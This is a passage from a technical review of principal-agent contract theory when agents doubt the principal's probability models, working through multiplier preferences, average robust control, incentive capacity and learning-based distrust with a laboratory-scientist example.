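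|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The imagined adversary distorts the odds under both actions, and doubt strengthens the incentive if he lowers the value of the discouraged action more. In the second row, doubt lowers the value of hard search by 0.15 and that of little search by 0.23. Hard search loses less because its success rate is 0.9, and the adversary faces a large penalty for making failure much more likely. In the first row, hard search loses 0.19 and little search 0.05, so the agency must offer a stronger incentive than it would to a worker who trusted the model. For small λ, the loss is proportional to the variance of the outcome, and doubt helps the agency when the success probabilities under the two actions sum to more than one.

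Van Nieuwerburgh's result therefore cannot hold for every labour market. Few people find a job in any one week however hard they search, and over so short a period doubt directly weakens the incentive to search. Doubt also changes how the worker values remaining unemployed, so its overall effect over a long spell depends on the calibration. Because multiplier preferences are equivalent to risk aversion, a more risk-averse worker with no doubts would behave the same way.

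He suggests that the theory could explain why several European countries paid constant benefits while American benefits soon ran out. Europeans changed jobs less often, so they had fewer observations to judge their chances by. This evidence is indirect, since low turnover does not measure how much workers doubt their chances, and the European and American systems differ in many other ways.

### Doubt on both sides

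Ghirardato's working paper *Agency Theory with Non-Additive Uncertainty* (1994) was an early study of hidden action in which both parties are unsure of the probabilities. It replaces probabilities with capacities, which are weights on events that need not add up to one. For example, someone who lacks confidence in the probabilities might give success and failure a weight of 0.4 each, leaving 0.2 unassigned. They would then value contracts as a maxmin decision maker would if the chance of success could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

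According to Kellner's comparison of the two models, Ghirardato's agent always gets exactly his outside option, and ambiguity aversion often raises the principal's profit. The best contract may even pay more after failure than after success. Kellner has a similar example, in which work succeeds with a known probability of 0.22, while coasting succeeds with probability 0 or 0.38, at even odds. If failure pays more, the agent fears that coasting will succeed too often. When he is averse enough to ambiguity, he acts as if coasting had a success rate above 0.22, so he works to fail more often. The contracts in Ghirardato's model are not especially simple. Rigotti's explanation is that the two-wage contract arises because one party is more confident than the other, and capacities offer no easy way to model that difference.

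When both parties have doubts, they can also share the uncertainty. In *Robust Security Design*, Lee and Rajan (2018) give multiplier preferences to an entrepreneur and to the investors who fund the project. If the investors can observe effort, then in good times they and the entrepreneur split any extra cash in fixed proportions, with the more distrustful side getting less. With λ = 2 for the entrepreneur and 0.5 for the investors, the investors get 80 per cent of each extra unit. In bad times, one side takes all the cash. The contract works like convertible debt, which the investors can exchange for shares, if they are the side that takes it, and like equity in an indebted firm if the entrepreneur does.

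When effort is hidden, investors get more of the cash in bad times, so that the entrepreneur suffers if the project does badly. Lee and Rajan extend an earlier model in which nobody has doubts and plain debt is the best security, provided that payments to investors may not fall as cash flow rises. In their own model, plain debt is best only if the entrepreneur has few doubts and the investors have many more. This fits venture capital better, since investors kept a substantial claim on good results in all 213 deals in a sample they cite. But two risk-averse parties would also share extra cash in fixed proportions, and other models explain convertible securities by hidden effort on both sides.

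### Agents who are wrong without doubting

All the agents so far have been cautious, including those who trusted the models and doubted only the pay scale. An agent can also be confident and mistaken, which affects what the principal can gain. If a cautious agent counts the principal's distribution among those he considers possible, with no penalty attached to it, he never values a contract at more than she expects it to pay. Her expected payment must therefore at least cover his effort and outside option. A confident agent who overrates his chances may accept less.

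Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, use an equilibrium named after Berk, whose theorem about misspecified learning appeared earlier, and John Nash. The agent has a list of models, none of them correct. Given the action he takes, he comes to believe the model closest to the truth in relative entropy, and that action must be best for him under that model. If B is the model he settles on, the constraint is

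E_{B_a*}[w] − c(a*) ≥ E_{B_a}[w] − c(a)

Li and Oikonomou show that a Bayesian learner's action frequencies converge to such an equilibrium when there are two actions. With three or more, the frequencies may not converge.

Suppose the scientist believes that one of the forecasts, 0.2 or 0.8, must be exactly right, but serious work succeeds 51 per cent of the time. After working long enough, he becomes convinced of 0.8, the closer of the two. He would then accept a bonus of 0.625 for success and nothing for failure, which costs the head only 0.32 on average, although his effort and outside option are worth 0.5. If the true rate is 49 per cent, he settles on 0.2 instead. He then thinks coasting succeeds more often than work does, so no bonus for success will keep him working. A tiny change in the true success rate can therefore completely change the best contract. Li and Oikonomou likewise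 find that even slight misspecification can greatly reduce the revenue from the best contract.

Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, extend the problem to a sequence of decisions, with delegation to AI systems as one motivation. The principal knows how each action changes the state, while the agent acts on a different model. She minimises the payments she expects under the true model, subject to an incentive constraint based on the agent's model. In 20 small simulated problems, each with five states, three actions and three steps, she promised more on average than she did to an agent who shared her model, but paid less. This is possible if she promises large payments in states that the agent thinks are more likely than they are. For example, if he gives a state a probability of 0.2 and its true probability is 0.05, a promised payment of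 2 in that state is worth 0.4 to him but costs her 0.1 on average.

To do this, the principal has to know what the agent believes. Yılmaz and colleagues let her start with a finite list of models he might hold and update their probabilities as she sees how he responds to her contracts. If his model is not on the list, her own set of models is also misspecified.

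## An agent who trusts the principal's weights but not her models

The scientist accepts the laboratory head's weights but doubts each of her forecasts. She therefore already knows part of what he believes, unlike the principal in the simulations of Yılmaz and colleagues. Mudekereza works out what contract she should offer him in this case.

### The one-period contract

Mudekereza calls the pair (µ, Q) a roadmap, a term from a management book by Loch and colleagues on highly uncertain projects. Each action a has its own set of models Q_a and its own weights µ_a. The agent values a contract x, in utils, by the average robust control criterion, which Lanzani derived from axioms, and then subtracts his effort:

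F_a(x) = −(1/λ) Σ_q µ_a(q) log E_q[exp(−λx)] − c(a)

The principal trusts the whole roadmap, so she computes the expected wage bill with the mean model. To induce the action a*, she minimises

Σ_y q̄_a*(y) h(x(y))

subject to

participation: F_a*(x) ≥ U₀

incentives: F_a*(x) ≥ F_a(x) for every other action a

As before, h(x) is the wage that gives the agent x utils. The problem differs from Grossman and Hart's only in how the agent values the contract.

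Mudekereza defends the principal's confidence by arguing that she designed the roadmap and oversees many scientists, which gives her a sense of the uncertainty across all their tasks. Running many projects protects her against bad luck in any one of them, but not against an error that all her forecasts share, which is the kind the scientist has in mind.

As in the standard model, the best contract gives the agent exactly his outside option. If he got more, the principal could lower his utility from every payment by the same amount. This would reduce his valuation of every action equally, so she would save money without changing what he does.

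At least one incentive constraint also binds, unless a* is the least costly action. If every incentive constraint were slack, the principal could move each payment slightly towards a flat payment of U₀ + c(a*) utils. F_a* is concave and the flat payment satisfies participation, so the agent would still accept, and a small enough move would not change his choice of action. Because he is risk-averse, the flatter contract would be cheaper. If a* is the least costly action, the flat payment is the best contract.

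Mudekereza proves that a best contract exists if some contract satisfies the constraints. This condition matters more when the agent distrusts the principal's models. In the laboratory, a large enough bonus would always make serious work worth the effort for a scientist who believed the forecasts, but there may be no such bonus for one who doubts them.

### Incentives that partly defeat themselves

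An extra util after outcome y raises the agent's valuation of action a by

π_a(y) = Σ_q µ_a(q) q(y) exp(−λx(y)) / E_q[exp(−λx)]

This is the average probability of y after the imagined adversary has distorted each model. Mudekereza calls these probabilities the agent's effective model, and they depend on the contract. When the principal pays more for an outcome, its effective probability falls, so the next util she adds there has less effect.

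In the laboratory example, serious work has a disutility of 0.25 utils, and the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 have equal weights. Coasting succeeds with probability 0.25. Mudekereza applies the same λ to every action, so I use λ = 2 for both serious work and coasting. The bonus in the table is the difference in utils between success and failure, and the last two columns do not subtract the disutility of effort.

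| Bonus | Effective chance of success, working | Effective chance of success, coasting | Advantage of work | Advantage if he trusted the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1.23 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.31 | 1.25 |

The bonus initially raises the advantage of working at a rate of 0.25 per util. That rate falls to 0.11 when the bonus reaches 1.23, which is just enough to cover the effort. The cheapest contract pays 0.12 utils after failure and 1.35 after success. With logarithmic utility, the expected wage bill is 2.50, compared with 1.86 for a scientist who trusts the forecasts.

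The advantage of work stays below 0.315 however large the bonus is. Mudekereza uses the term "incentive capacity" for the largest advantage that any contract can create. It is inversely proportional to λ, because doubling λ and halving every payoff halves the value of each action before subtracting effort. Here it is 0.629/λ, so no contract can induce the work if λ is above about 2.5.

The assumption of a common λ makes a large difference. If the scientist trusts the undisputed success rate from coasting and applies λ = 2 only to the forecasts for serious work, each util of bonus adds 0.25 to the value of coasting without limit, while the value of work can't exceed 0.46. The advantage of work peaks at about 0.10 when the bonus is 0.8, and raising the bonus further reduces it. No bonus can induce the work unless λ is below about 0.78.

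Mudekereza presents self-defeating incentives as unique to agents who use robust control. But if each action has only one model, such an agent is a multiplier agent, and greater risk aversion would produce the same choices. A ceiling on incentives is therefore not enough to show that an agent distrusts the models. With several models, distrust and greater risk aversion are no longer equivalent, and they differ in how the agent responds when the principal changes the list of models.

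### Does distrust make contracts complicated?

Mudekereza argues that self-defeating incentives typically make the best contract nonlinear, and gives an example with three outcomes. The easy action L requires no effort, and the hard action H has a disutility of 1 util. The two models for H have equal weights.

| Model | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
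| H, first model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| H, second model | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

No contract that gives the agent α + βy utils after outcome y can induce H. Both models for H spread the outcomes more widely than L does, and exp(−λβy) is convex in y, so its expectation is higher under either model for H. A higher expectation means a lower valuation, so the agent would choose L even if H took no effort.

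But all three distributions have a mean of 1. An agent who trusted them completely would value the contract at α + β under either action, so he too would choose L to save the effort. A wage linear in the outcome would also fail for him, because he is risk-averse and H is riskier. So linear contracts fail here whether or not the agent has doubts.

What works is to pay the same bonus for both extremes. The total probability of an extreme outcome is 0.1 under L and 0.6 or 0.9 under H. A trusting agent needs a bonus of 1/(0.75 − 0.1) = 1.54 utils, while an agent with λ = 1 needs 1.92. As the bonus grows, the advantage of H before effort approaches

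(1/λ)(log 0.9 − ½ log 0.4 − ½ log 0.1) = (1/λ) log 4.5 ≈ 1.504/λ

The bonus can therefore induce H if λ is below about 1.5. No other contract does better, because outcomes 0 and 2 are equally likely under every model. The agent's valuation thus depends only on the average of exp(−λx) across these two outcomes, and equal payments can produce any such average.

A small change to the example isolates the effect of distrust. If we move a probability of 0.05 from outcome 0 to outcome 2 in both models for H, their means rise to 1.1, and a trusting agent now chooses H if he gets 10 utils for each unit of output. For an agent with λ = 1, no linear contract gives H an advantage of even 0.01 utils. Outcome 0 is still at least five times as likely under H as under L, and he fears that outcome when a linear contract is steep. The equal bonus of 1.92 still works because the total probability of an extreme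 outcome hasn't changed. Distrust can therefore rule out a linear contract that would otherwise work, as Mudekereza claims, but the original example doesn't show this.

### Does more distrust cost more?

A rise in λ lowers the agent's valuation of every uncertain contract, but the incentive constraint depends on which action's value falls more. Let K_a(x, λ) be the average relative entropy of the adversary's distorted models with respect to the structured ones under action a. The derivative of F_a with respect to λ is −K_a/λ². Mudekereza concludes that more distrust never lowers the wage bill if K_a* is at least as large as K_a for every other action a, every contract x and every λ.

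Requiring this of every contract is too demanding. Suppose there are two outcomes and one model for each action, with success rates of 0.5 for work and 0.25 for coasting. Consider a contract that pays 1 util for failure and nothing for success. If the agent trusts the models, work is worth 0.25 less than coasting, before counting effort. If λ is very large, each action is worth the lowest payoff, zero, and the difference vanishes. Distrust has made work more attractive relative to coasting under this contract, so the condition fails.

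The same argument applies whenever the two mean models differ, because some contract must then give a* the lower expected utility, so the condition can hold only if the mean models are the same. In that case, the difference between F_a* and F_a approaches c(a) − c(a*) both as λ goes to zero and as λ grows, and it never rises in between, so it is constant. A contract can then induce a* only if a* is already the least costly action, in which case flat pay is best and λ is irrelevant. The proposition is correct but covers no case in which distrust affects the wage bill.

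Its conclusion still holds in the two-outcome case. Let work succeed with probability θ and coasting with a lower probability p, and let Δ be the extra effort that work requires. Both constraints bind, and solving them gives the payments after failure and success:

x₀ = U₀ + c(a) − (1/λ) log[1 + p(1 − exp(−λΔ))/(θ − p)]

x₁ = U₀ + c(a*) − (1/λ) log[1 − (1 − θ)(exp(λΔ) − 1)/(θ − p)]

Each expression in square brackets is a concave function of λ that equals 1 at λ = 0. Its logarithm is therefore concave and starts at zero, so the logarithm divided by λ falls as λ rises. Both payments increase with distrust, and so does the wage bill.

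This is true even where doubt strengthens incentives, as it did for the job seeker whose chance of finding work rose from 0.6 to 0.9 with hard search. Suppose hard search costs him 0.3 utils and leaving is worth 0.6. If he has no doubts, the cheapest contract pays him 0 utils after failure and 1 after success. With λ = 2, it pays 0.28 after failure and 1.06 after success. The bonus falls from 1 to 0.78, but he needs higher pay overall to accept a contract whose odds he distrusts.

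For the laboratory's two forecasts, the wage bill also rises with λ, slowly at first and then steeply as λ approaches its limit:

| λ | Utils after failure | Utils after success | Expected wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 2.50 |
| 2.4 | 0.13 | 1.84 | 3.72 |
| above 2.51 | no contract works | | |

This pattern isn't general, however. With more widely spread forecasts, a scientist with doubts can cost less than one without.

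### Spreading the models

Mudekereza's main static result is that the principal gains from a mean-preserving spread of the models for the intended action. The proof takes one application of Jensen's inequality. Fix a contract x and write M(q) for E_q[exp(−λx)], which is linear in q. Replace a model q with two equally weighted models, q′ and q″, whose average is q. Because −log is a convex function,

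−½ log M(q′) − ½ log M(q″) ≥ −log M(q)

Dividing by λ shows that the agent values the contract at least as highly after the split. The same reasoning covers any mean-preserving spread.

The wage bill then cannot rise. The spread raises F_a* and leaves the other valuations unchanged, so every contract that satisfied the constraints still does. The mean model is also unchanged, so each contract costs the same as before. If the spread makes the agent strictly better off under the old best contract, the principal can subtract his gain from every payment and save money.

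The gain is strict only if the models differ about something that affects pay. For example, if the scientist gets the same bonus for a modest success as for an excellent one, two forecasts that disagree only about how successes divide between modest and excellent are no better for the head than one forecast.

In the next table, the forecasts for serious work have equal weights and a mean of 0.5, and λ = 2. The first two columns of values are for the bet that pays 1 util on success, and the last two are for the contract with the average robust control agent.

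| Forecasts | Average robust control | Smooth ambiguity | Incentive capacity | Expected wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.500 | 0.203 | no contract works |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.342 | 0.415 | 0.314 | 2.50 |
| 0.05, 0.95 | 0.442 | 0.320 | 0.618 | 1.84 |
| 0, 1 | 0.500 | 0.283 | unlimited | 1.75 |

The last row is a limiting case, since Mudekereza requires every outcome to be possible under every model. A head who presents only her best estimate of 0.5 can't get the work done at any price, but she can if she presents forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8. With forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95, the wage bill is below the 1.86 she would pay a scientist with no doubts, because the spread removes most of his fear about working while he still distrusts the odds he would face if he coasted.

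The smooth ambiguity agent, who trusts each model but doubts the weights, has the opposite preference. He averages exp(−λE_q[x]) over the models. A spread in the models' forecasts raises that average because the exponential function is convex, so he prefers the single forecast. Someone who follows the worst-case rule in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* would prefer it too.

The chain rule for relative entropy, which Hansen and Miao use to separate the two doubts, explains the reversal. A spread moves uncertainty from inside the models to the choice between them. This helps an agent who trusts the weights, because the adversary can no longer distort that part of the uncertainty.

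An agent may have some of each doubt. With distrust λ of the models and λ_µ of the weights, his valuation before effort is

−(1/λ_µ) log Σ_q µ(q) M(q)^(λ_µ/λ)

The power function is concave if λ_µ is below λ and convex if it is above. A spread therefore helps if the agent doubts the weights less than the models, hurts if he doubts the weights more, and makes no difference if he doubts both equally.

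The principal gains only from spreading the models for the action she wants. Suppose she presents forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 for serious work, and also replaces the single rate of 0.25 for coasting with equally weighted rates of 0.05 and 0.45. Coasting becomes more attractive, and the wage bill rises from 2.50 to 2.78. In Kellner's model, spreading the rates for coasting lowered the wage bill because his agent disliked the ambiguity.

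### The same forecast in other words

Mudekereza concludes that managers should share the full range of scenarios with staff who doubt the models, rather than a single best guess. The bottom row of the table raises a difficulty for this advice, because any forecast of 0.5 can be rewritten as two equally weighted scenarios, one in which the project is certain to succeed and one in which it is certain to fail. Both descriptions imply the same odds for this project and contain the same knowledge of chemistry. Yet the scientist won't work for any bonus if he is given the single forecast, and behaves as if he had no doubts about the work if he is given the two scenarios.

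The head can redescribe any forecast q in the same way. If she lists each outcome y as a separate scenario with weight q(y), each scenario makes its outcome certain, so the adversary cannot distort it. The scientist then values every contract at its expected utility under q, whatever λ is.

When the scenarios are extreme, the head can sometimes induce serious work by paying for failure. With forecasts of 0.01 and 0.99 for serious work and λ = 2, a payment of about 2.1 utils would do so. This works even though serious work makes failure less likely than coasting does, because the scientist is confident that about half of all serious projects fail but distrusts the higher failure rate from coasting.

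One defence is that anyone who lists models is making a claim about the world. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 imply that some projects nearly always fail and others nearly always succeed. The scientist should accept even weights on these forecasts only if the laboratory has a record of how often each kind of project occurs. Its record of hard and easy projects doesn't show this, so his trust in the old weights gives him no reason to trust the new ones.

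If success is certain under one model and failure is certain under the other, the weight on the first is the overall success rate. The scientist has not accepted that rate for the new project, so the redescription appears to remove the doubt only by assuming that the scientist accepts the rate.

He might also doubt the sharper forecasts more. A claim that a new compound will work 95 times in 100 leaves more room for an unforeseen obstacle than a claim of 80 times in 100. If he raises λ from 2 to about 4 when the forecasts change from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.05 and 0.95, the bet is again worth 0.342 to him, so he gains nothing from the wider spread. In Mudekereza's result, λ stays fixed as the list changes.

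These replies limit the result but don't refute it. If the laboratory can sort projects into kinds and count them, telling the scientist about the kinds can reduce his fear and lower the wage bill. Otherwise, a longer list of scenarios only restates the same forecast, and a scientist who notices this has no reason to change his valuation.

### Weights chosen to motivate

So far the weights came from the records, but Mudekereza also considers a principal who can choose them. She starts from a credible baseline µ₀, and announcing other weights µ costs her (1/ρ)KL(µ‖µ₀), so a larger ρ lowers the cost of departing from the baseline. She chooses the contract and the weights together to minimise the expected wage bill plus this cost, and the agent evaluates the contract using the weights she announces.

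Let m(q) be the agent's multiplier value of the best contract x under model q. Let η and β measure how much a small relaxation of the participation and incentive constraints would save the principal. Apart from a constant that makes them add up to one, the best weights are

µ(q) ∝ µ₀(q) exp(ρ[(η + β)m(q) − E_q[h(x)]])

This is exponential tilting again, but here the principal tilts the weights to encourage the agent. A model gains weight if it makes the contract look attractive to the agent and loses weight if it predicts a high wage bill.

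In the laboratory, with λ = 2 and ρ = 1, the head would raise the weight on the optimistic forecast from 0.5 to about 0.72. The scientist would then work for 0.15 utils after failure and 0.84 after success. If the even weights are right, the head's expected wage bill would fall from 2.50 to 1.74. At those weights, however, the scientist would value the contract at only 0.17 utils net of effort, less than the 0.25 he could get by leaving.

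The formula understates the principal's temptation to overstate the optimistic forecast's weight, because it computes the wage bill with the announced weights. The optimistic forecast predicts more successes and therefore more bonuses, so a higher announced weight raises the computed wage bill, which discourages her from overstating it. A principal who privately believes the baseline would compute the wage bill with µ₀ instead. Without that deterrent, she would announce about 0.75.

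It is unclear why the scientist would believe the weights the principal announces. Mudekereza justifies the scientist's trust by the organisation's track record in classifying projects and by beliefs that its members share. These are reasons to trust weights taken from the records, but not weights adjusted to get more work out of him. The credibility cost reduces the principal's gain from exaggerating, but it does not model how the scientist reasons. He can ignore the announcement if he knows the baseline, or work backwards from the announced 0.72 to the baseline of 0.5 if he knows only how she chooses.

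The agent could also check the principal's weights against past projects. If he looked up 20 and half were hard, the odds against a weight of 0.72 on the easy kind would be about nine to one. He would keep believing an exaggeration of this size only if the organisation kept its records closed.

Schumacher and Thysen (2022), in *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations*, study an agent who also has a misspecified model of the project but fits it to the objective probability distribution. Under mild restrictions, her beliefs about what happens when she takes the intended action are correct, so the best contract does not exploit her. The scientist has no such protection, because nobody has data on the new compound. A principal who chooses the weights causes the mistake she takes advantage of, whereas the principal in Yılmaz and colleagues' model takes advantage of a mistake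 she did not cause.

Trust is easier to justify if the head cannot adjust the weights to suit the contract. The laboratory could fix the weights by a set procedure before she designs the pay scale, or let the scientist see the count of hard and easy projects. Without a safeguard like these, a scientist who understands her motives should doubt the weights as well as the forecasts. His λ_µ is then above zero, which shrinks the gain from showing him two forecasts instead of one. For the bet with forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 and λ = 2, the gain falls from 0.059 utils to 0.043 if λ_µ is 0.5.

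## Doubt that changes with the evidence

So far the scientist has made a single decision with a fixed λ. In a longer project he sees results as he goes, and they may change both the weights and how much he distrusts the forecasts. If he plans ahead, he has to allow for these changes. A cautious person can make plans that he knows he will later abandon.

### Plans that survive new information

Suppose two plans are identical up to today, and tomorrow a person will consider the first at least as good as the second whatever happens. If the person's preferences are dynamically consistent, they also consider the first plan at least as good today. For an expected-utility maximiser, dynamic consistency is equivalent to updating by Bayes' rule.

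Maxmin preferences can fail this test. Suppose the project consists of two trials with the same success rate, and the scientist applies maxmin to the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8. A bet pays 1 util if the two trials have different results. The chance of that is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 under either forecast, so he prefers the bet to a sure 0.25 utils. After the first trial, the bet pays only if the second has the opposite result. Whether the first succeeded or failed, the chance of that is 0.2 under one of the forecasts, so he values the bet at 0.2 utils. He therefore knows before the first trial that he will want to exchange the bet for 0.25 utils after it.

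Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, work out when such reversals cannot happen. In the journal version, Epstein and Schneider (2003) state that maxmin preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set of priors is rectangular and the person updates each prior by Bayes' rule. To make his set rectangular, the scientist has to add the missing combinations of probabilities across the two trials. One of them is a process in which each result has a 0.8 chance of being repeated, which neither forecast implies. The bet is then worth 0.2 from the start.

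This repair can throw away information. In Ellsberg's urn with three colours, the chance of red is exactly one third. Suppose a person will first learn whether the ball is yellow. The chance of "not yellow" is one third if the urn has no black balls, and the chance of red given "not yellow" is one third if it has no yellow ones. A rectangular set must include a model that combines these two chances, which makes the chance of red one ninth. The person therefore undervalues a bet on red, even though he knows its odds. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency can be limiting, but reply that a theory without it has to explain how a person settles the conflict between what he wants today and what he will want tomorrow.

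### Penalties that add up over time

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, which appeared in a journal in 2006, extend the result to preferences with a penalty. Write p(G) for the probability of a first result G under the distribution p, and p_G for the later probabilities that p implies after G. The imagined adversary can choose p at the outset and pay c(p). Alternatively, he can begin with another distribution p′ that gives the same odds for the first result, wait for that result, and then pay to change the later odds to p_G. Preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if he gains nothing by waiting:

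c(p) = min_{p′} { c(p′) + β Σ_G p(G) c_G(p_G) }

Here β is the discount factor, c_G is the penalty the person faces after G, and he updates by Bayes' rule. When every penalty is zero or infinite, this "no-gain condition" is the same as rectangularity.

Multiplier preferences meet the condition because of the chain rule for relative entropy. Without discounting, the penalty for distorting the whole process equals the penalty for distorting the first result plus the p(G)-weighted average of the later penalties. Mean-variance preferences do not meet it because their squared penalty weights the later penalties by p(G)²/q(G), so the adversary can sometimes lower the total penalty by delaying distortions.

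### ARC one step at a time

Lanzani's decision maker looks only at the current period. Mudekereza gives the average robust control criterion a forward-looking form by applying it separately at each date. Let z(y) be the utility the scientist gets today after outcome y plus the value of continuing from there. With weights µ_t and distrust λ_t, he values the current action at

−(1/λ_t) Σ_q µ_t(q) log E_q[exp(−λ_t z)]

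minus his effort. As in the one-period criterion, the adversary may distort each model but not the current weights. The scientist works backwards from the last date. Mudekereza shows that the result satisfies the no-gain condition, so his preferences are dynamically consistent.

The adversary cannot change the scientist's current weights, however, but he can influence later ones by making some results more likely. Suppose a bet yields 1 util if the second of two trials succeeds, with the usual forecasts, even initial weights and λ fixed at 2. If the scientist will not see the first result, the bet is worth 0.342, as before. If he will see it, the bet will be worth 0.490 after a success and 0.194 after a failure, and working backward gives a value of 0.328 today. The value is lower because the adversary can make a failure in the first trial more likely, and a failure lowers tomorrow's weight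 on the optimistic model. The scientist would therefore give up 0.014 utils to avoid learning the first result.

### Trusted weights, doubted likelihoods

Bayes' rule updates the weights using the models' likelihoods, which are the probabilities they assign to the evidence. The scientist doubts these probabilities. In an earlier example, using them raised the weight on the optimistic model to 0.8 after one success, instead of the correct 0.6.

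Lanzani derives Bayes' rule from an axiom about bets on which model fits best. The axiom requires a person who has seen some evidence to rank two such bets as he would have ranked them beforehand if each payoff had been multiplied by the probability of the evidence under the corresponding model. This is reasonable if he believes those probabilities. But the axiom also assumes that he should use them when he doesn't believe them, which is the point in dispute.

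Lanzani's defence draws on Savage, who advised people to reduce a complicated "large world" to a manageable small one. A person uses Bayes' rule within the small world, separately checks how well that world describes what he sees, and becomes more cautious if the fit is poor. But caution about payoffs does not correct the weights. Lanzani cites a 2024 result by Tomasz Strzalecki that points to a more direct remedy. A person who doubts the likelihoods can react less strongly to evidence than Bayes' rule requires. If the scientist took the square root of the likelihood ratio, for example, one success would raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.67.

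### Letting the fit determine the doubt

To measure fit, Lanzani compares the best structured model with the best model of any kind. After t results, the log-likelihood ratio is

LLR_t = log [ max_p Π p(y_i) / max_q Π q(y_i) ]

where the products run over the results, p is any distribution and q is a structured model. The degree of distrust is then

λ_t = LLR_t / (γt)

The constant γ measures how much unexplained evidence the person tolerates, so he reacts less when γ is larger. Lanzani writes c for Mudekereza's γ.

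If the person has always taken the same action, the best model of any kind is the observed frequency of each outcome, and LLR_t/t is the relative entropy from those frequencies to the closest structured model. If 50 of 100 trials succeed, the relative entropy to each laboratory forecast is 0.223, so λ = 0.89 when γ = 0.25. If 80 succeed, the optimistic forecast fits exactly and λ is zero.

Lanzani justifies the rule by its long-run performance. He illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. On each toss, a person can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1 util, or stay out. The person considers only two models, one with a 0.9 chance of heads and the other with a 0.4 chance. The second is closer to the truth, so an expected-utility maximiser comes to believe it, bets on tails, and loses an average of 0.2 utils per toss.

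A person who doubts the 0.4 model stays out once λ exceeds log 1.5, or about 0.41. The relative entropy of the true rate with respect to the model is 0.081, so λ settles at 0.081/γ under Lanzani's rule. He therefore stays out if γ is below 0.2.

| Type of agent | Long-run λ | Behaviour | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | bets on tails | −0.2 |
| Statistically sophisticated, γ = 0.5 | 0.16 | bets on tails | −0.2 |
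| Statistically sophisticated, γ = 0.1 | 0.81 | stays out | 0 |
| Demanding | grows without limit | stays out | 0 |

The lenient agent's λ shrinks relative to the average log-likelihood ratio, because he blames too much of the poor fit on chance. The demanding agent's λ grows relative to that average. He might divide the log-likelihood ratio by √t instead of t, as if even a small sample should match the model closely. He does well with this coin but badly if a model is only slightly wrong. If the true chance of heads were 0.41, he would still eventually stay out and give up 0.18 utils per toss, while the sophisticated agent with γ = 0.1 would have a λ of about 0.002 and bet on tails.

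Lanzani proves that under certain conditions the sophisticated rule, with a suitable γ, is both "safe" and "consistent". Safe means that a person who follows the rule earns almost as much as they could guarantee whatever the outcomes, and consistent means that they earn almost as much as the best action would if the models are nearly right. In some decision problems no lenient or demanding rule is both. The right γ depends on the problem, so an employer cannot use the theorem to predict the γ of her staff.

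If behaviour settles and the models are wrong, each type of agent ends up using a familiar criterion. The lenient agent maximises expected utility under the closest models. The demanding agent applies maxmin to all distributions that give zero probability to outcomes the models rule out. The sophisticated agent applies ARC to the closest models, with λ equal to the remaining relative entropy divided by γ. If a model is exactly right about the action he settles on, his doubt disappears.

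Behaviour need not settle down. In Lanzani's example, a central bank uses models that omit the effect of an aggressive policy on the variability of inflation, which it increases. While the bank follows a conservative policy, its models fit well and λ falls, until the aggressive policy looks attractive and the bank switches to it. The models then fit poorly, so λ rises and the bank returns to the conservative policy.

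Tax behaviour offers some indirect evidence for the rule. People who mistake their average tax rate for the rate on their next earnings should work too much under a progressive tax. Lanzani cites Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky, who found in 2020 that around 40 per cent of people held beliefs of this kind but 20 per cent fewer acted on them. Doubt could explain the gap, since a person whose tax bills did not fit his simple model would trust it less and cut back his work. Other kinds of caution could also explain it.

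### Why early success can end a project

Mudekereza applies this rule to Gustavo Manso's (2011) two-period model of innovation. In each period the scientist can do routine work, which takes no effort and succeeds with a known probability of 0.3, or research, which takes effort that lowers his utility by 0.2. Research has a success rate of 0.5 under the optimistic model and near zero under the pessimistic model. The initial weight on the optimistic model is 0.65.

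If research succeeds in the first period, the pessimistic model is almost ruled out, and the laboratory head can offer a smaller bonus. Considering one period alone, a scientist with no doubts would have needed a success bonus of 8 utils to choose research at the start, because the mean success rate was only 0.325. After the success, a bonus of 1 util is enough.

But the success also raises λ. The model of any kind that best fits a single success gives success a probability of one, while the best structured model gives it 0.5. Hence

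λ = −(1/γ) log 0.5 = 0.693/γ

With a bonus of B utils for a second success, the advantage of research over routine work, before effort, is

(1/λ) log [ (0.7 + 0.3e^(−λB)) / (0.5 + 0.5e^(−λB)) ]

It rises with B towards (1/λ) log(0.7/0.5) = 0.336/λ, which is the incentive capacity in this case. The effort costs 0.2, so no contract can sustain research if λ is above 0.336/0.2 = 1.68. For a safe success rate p, an optimistic rate θ and an effort cost k, the threshold is

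λ* = (1/k) log [ (1 − p)/(1 − θ) ]

The outcome depends heavily on γ:

| γ | λ after a success | Incentive capacity | Bonus that sustains research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.77 | 0.12 | none |
| 0.41 | 1.68 | 0.20 | none; this is the threshold |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.13 |
| no doubt | 0 | unlimited | 1 |

Mudekereza calls the first case a "breakthrough trap". The head's profit no longer depends on how valuable a second success would be, because she cannot get the scientist to try for one. The theorem covers pessimistic rates close enough to zero, but the trap can also occur at less extreme rates. For example, with a pessimistic rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.25, the capacity is only 0.10.

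### Does one success justify so much doubt?

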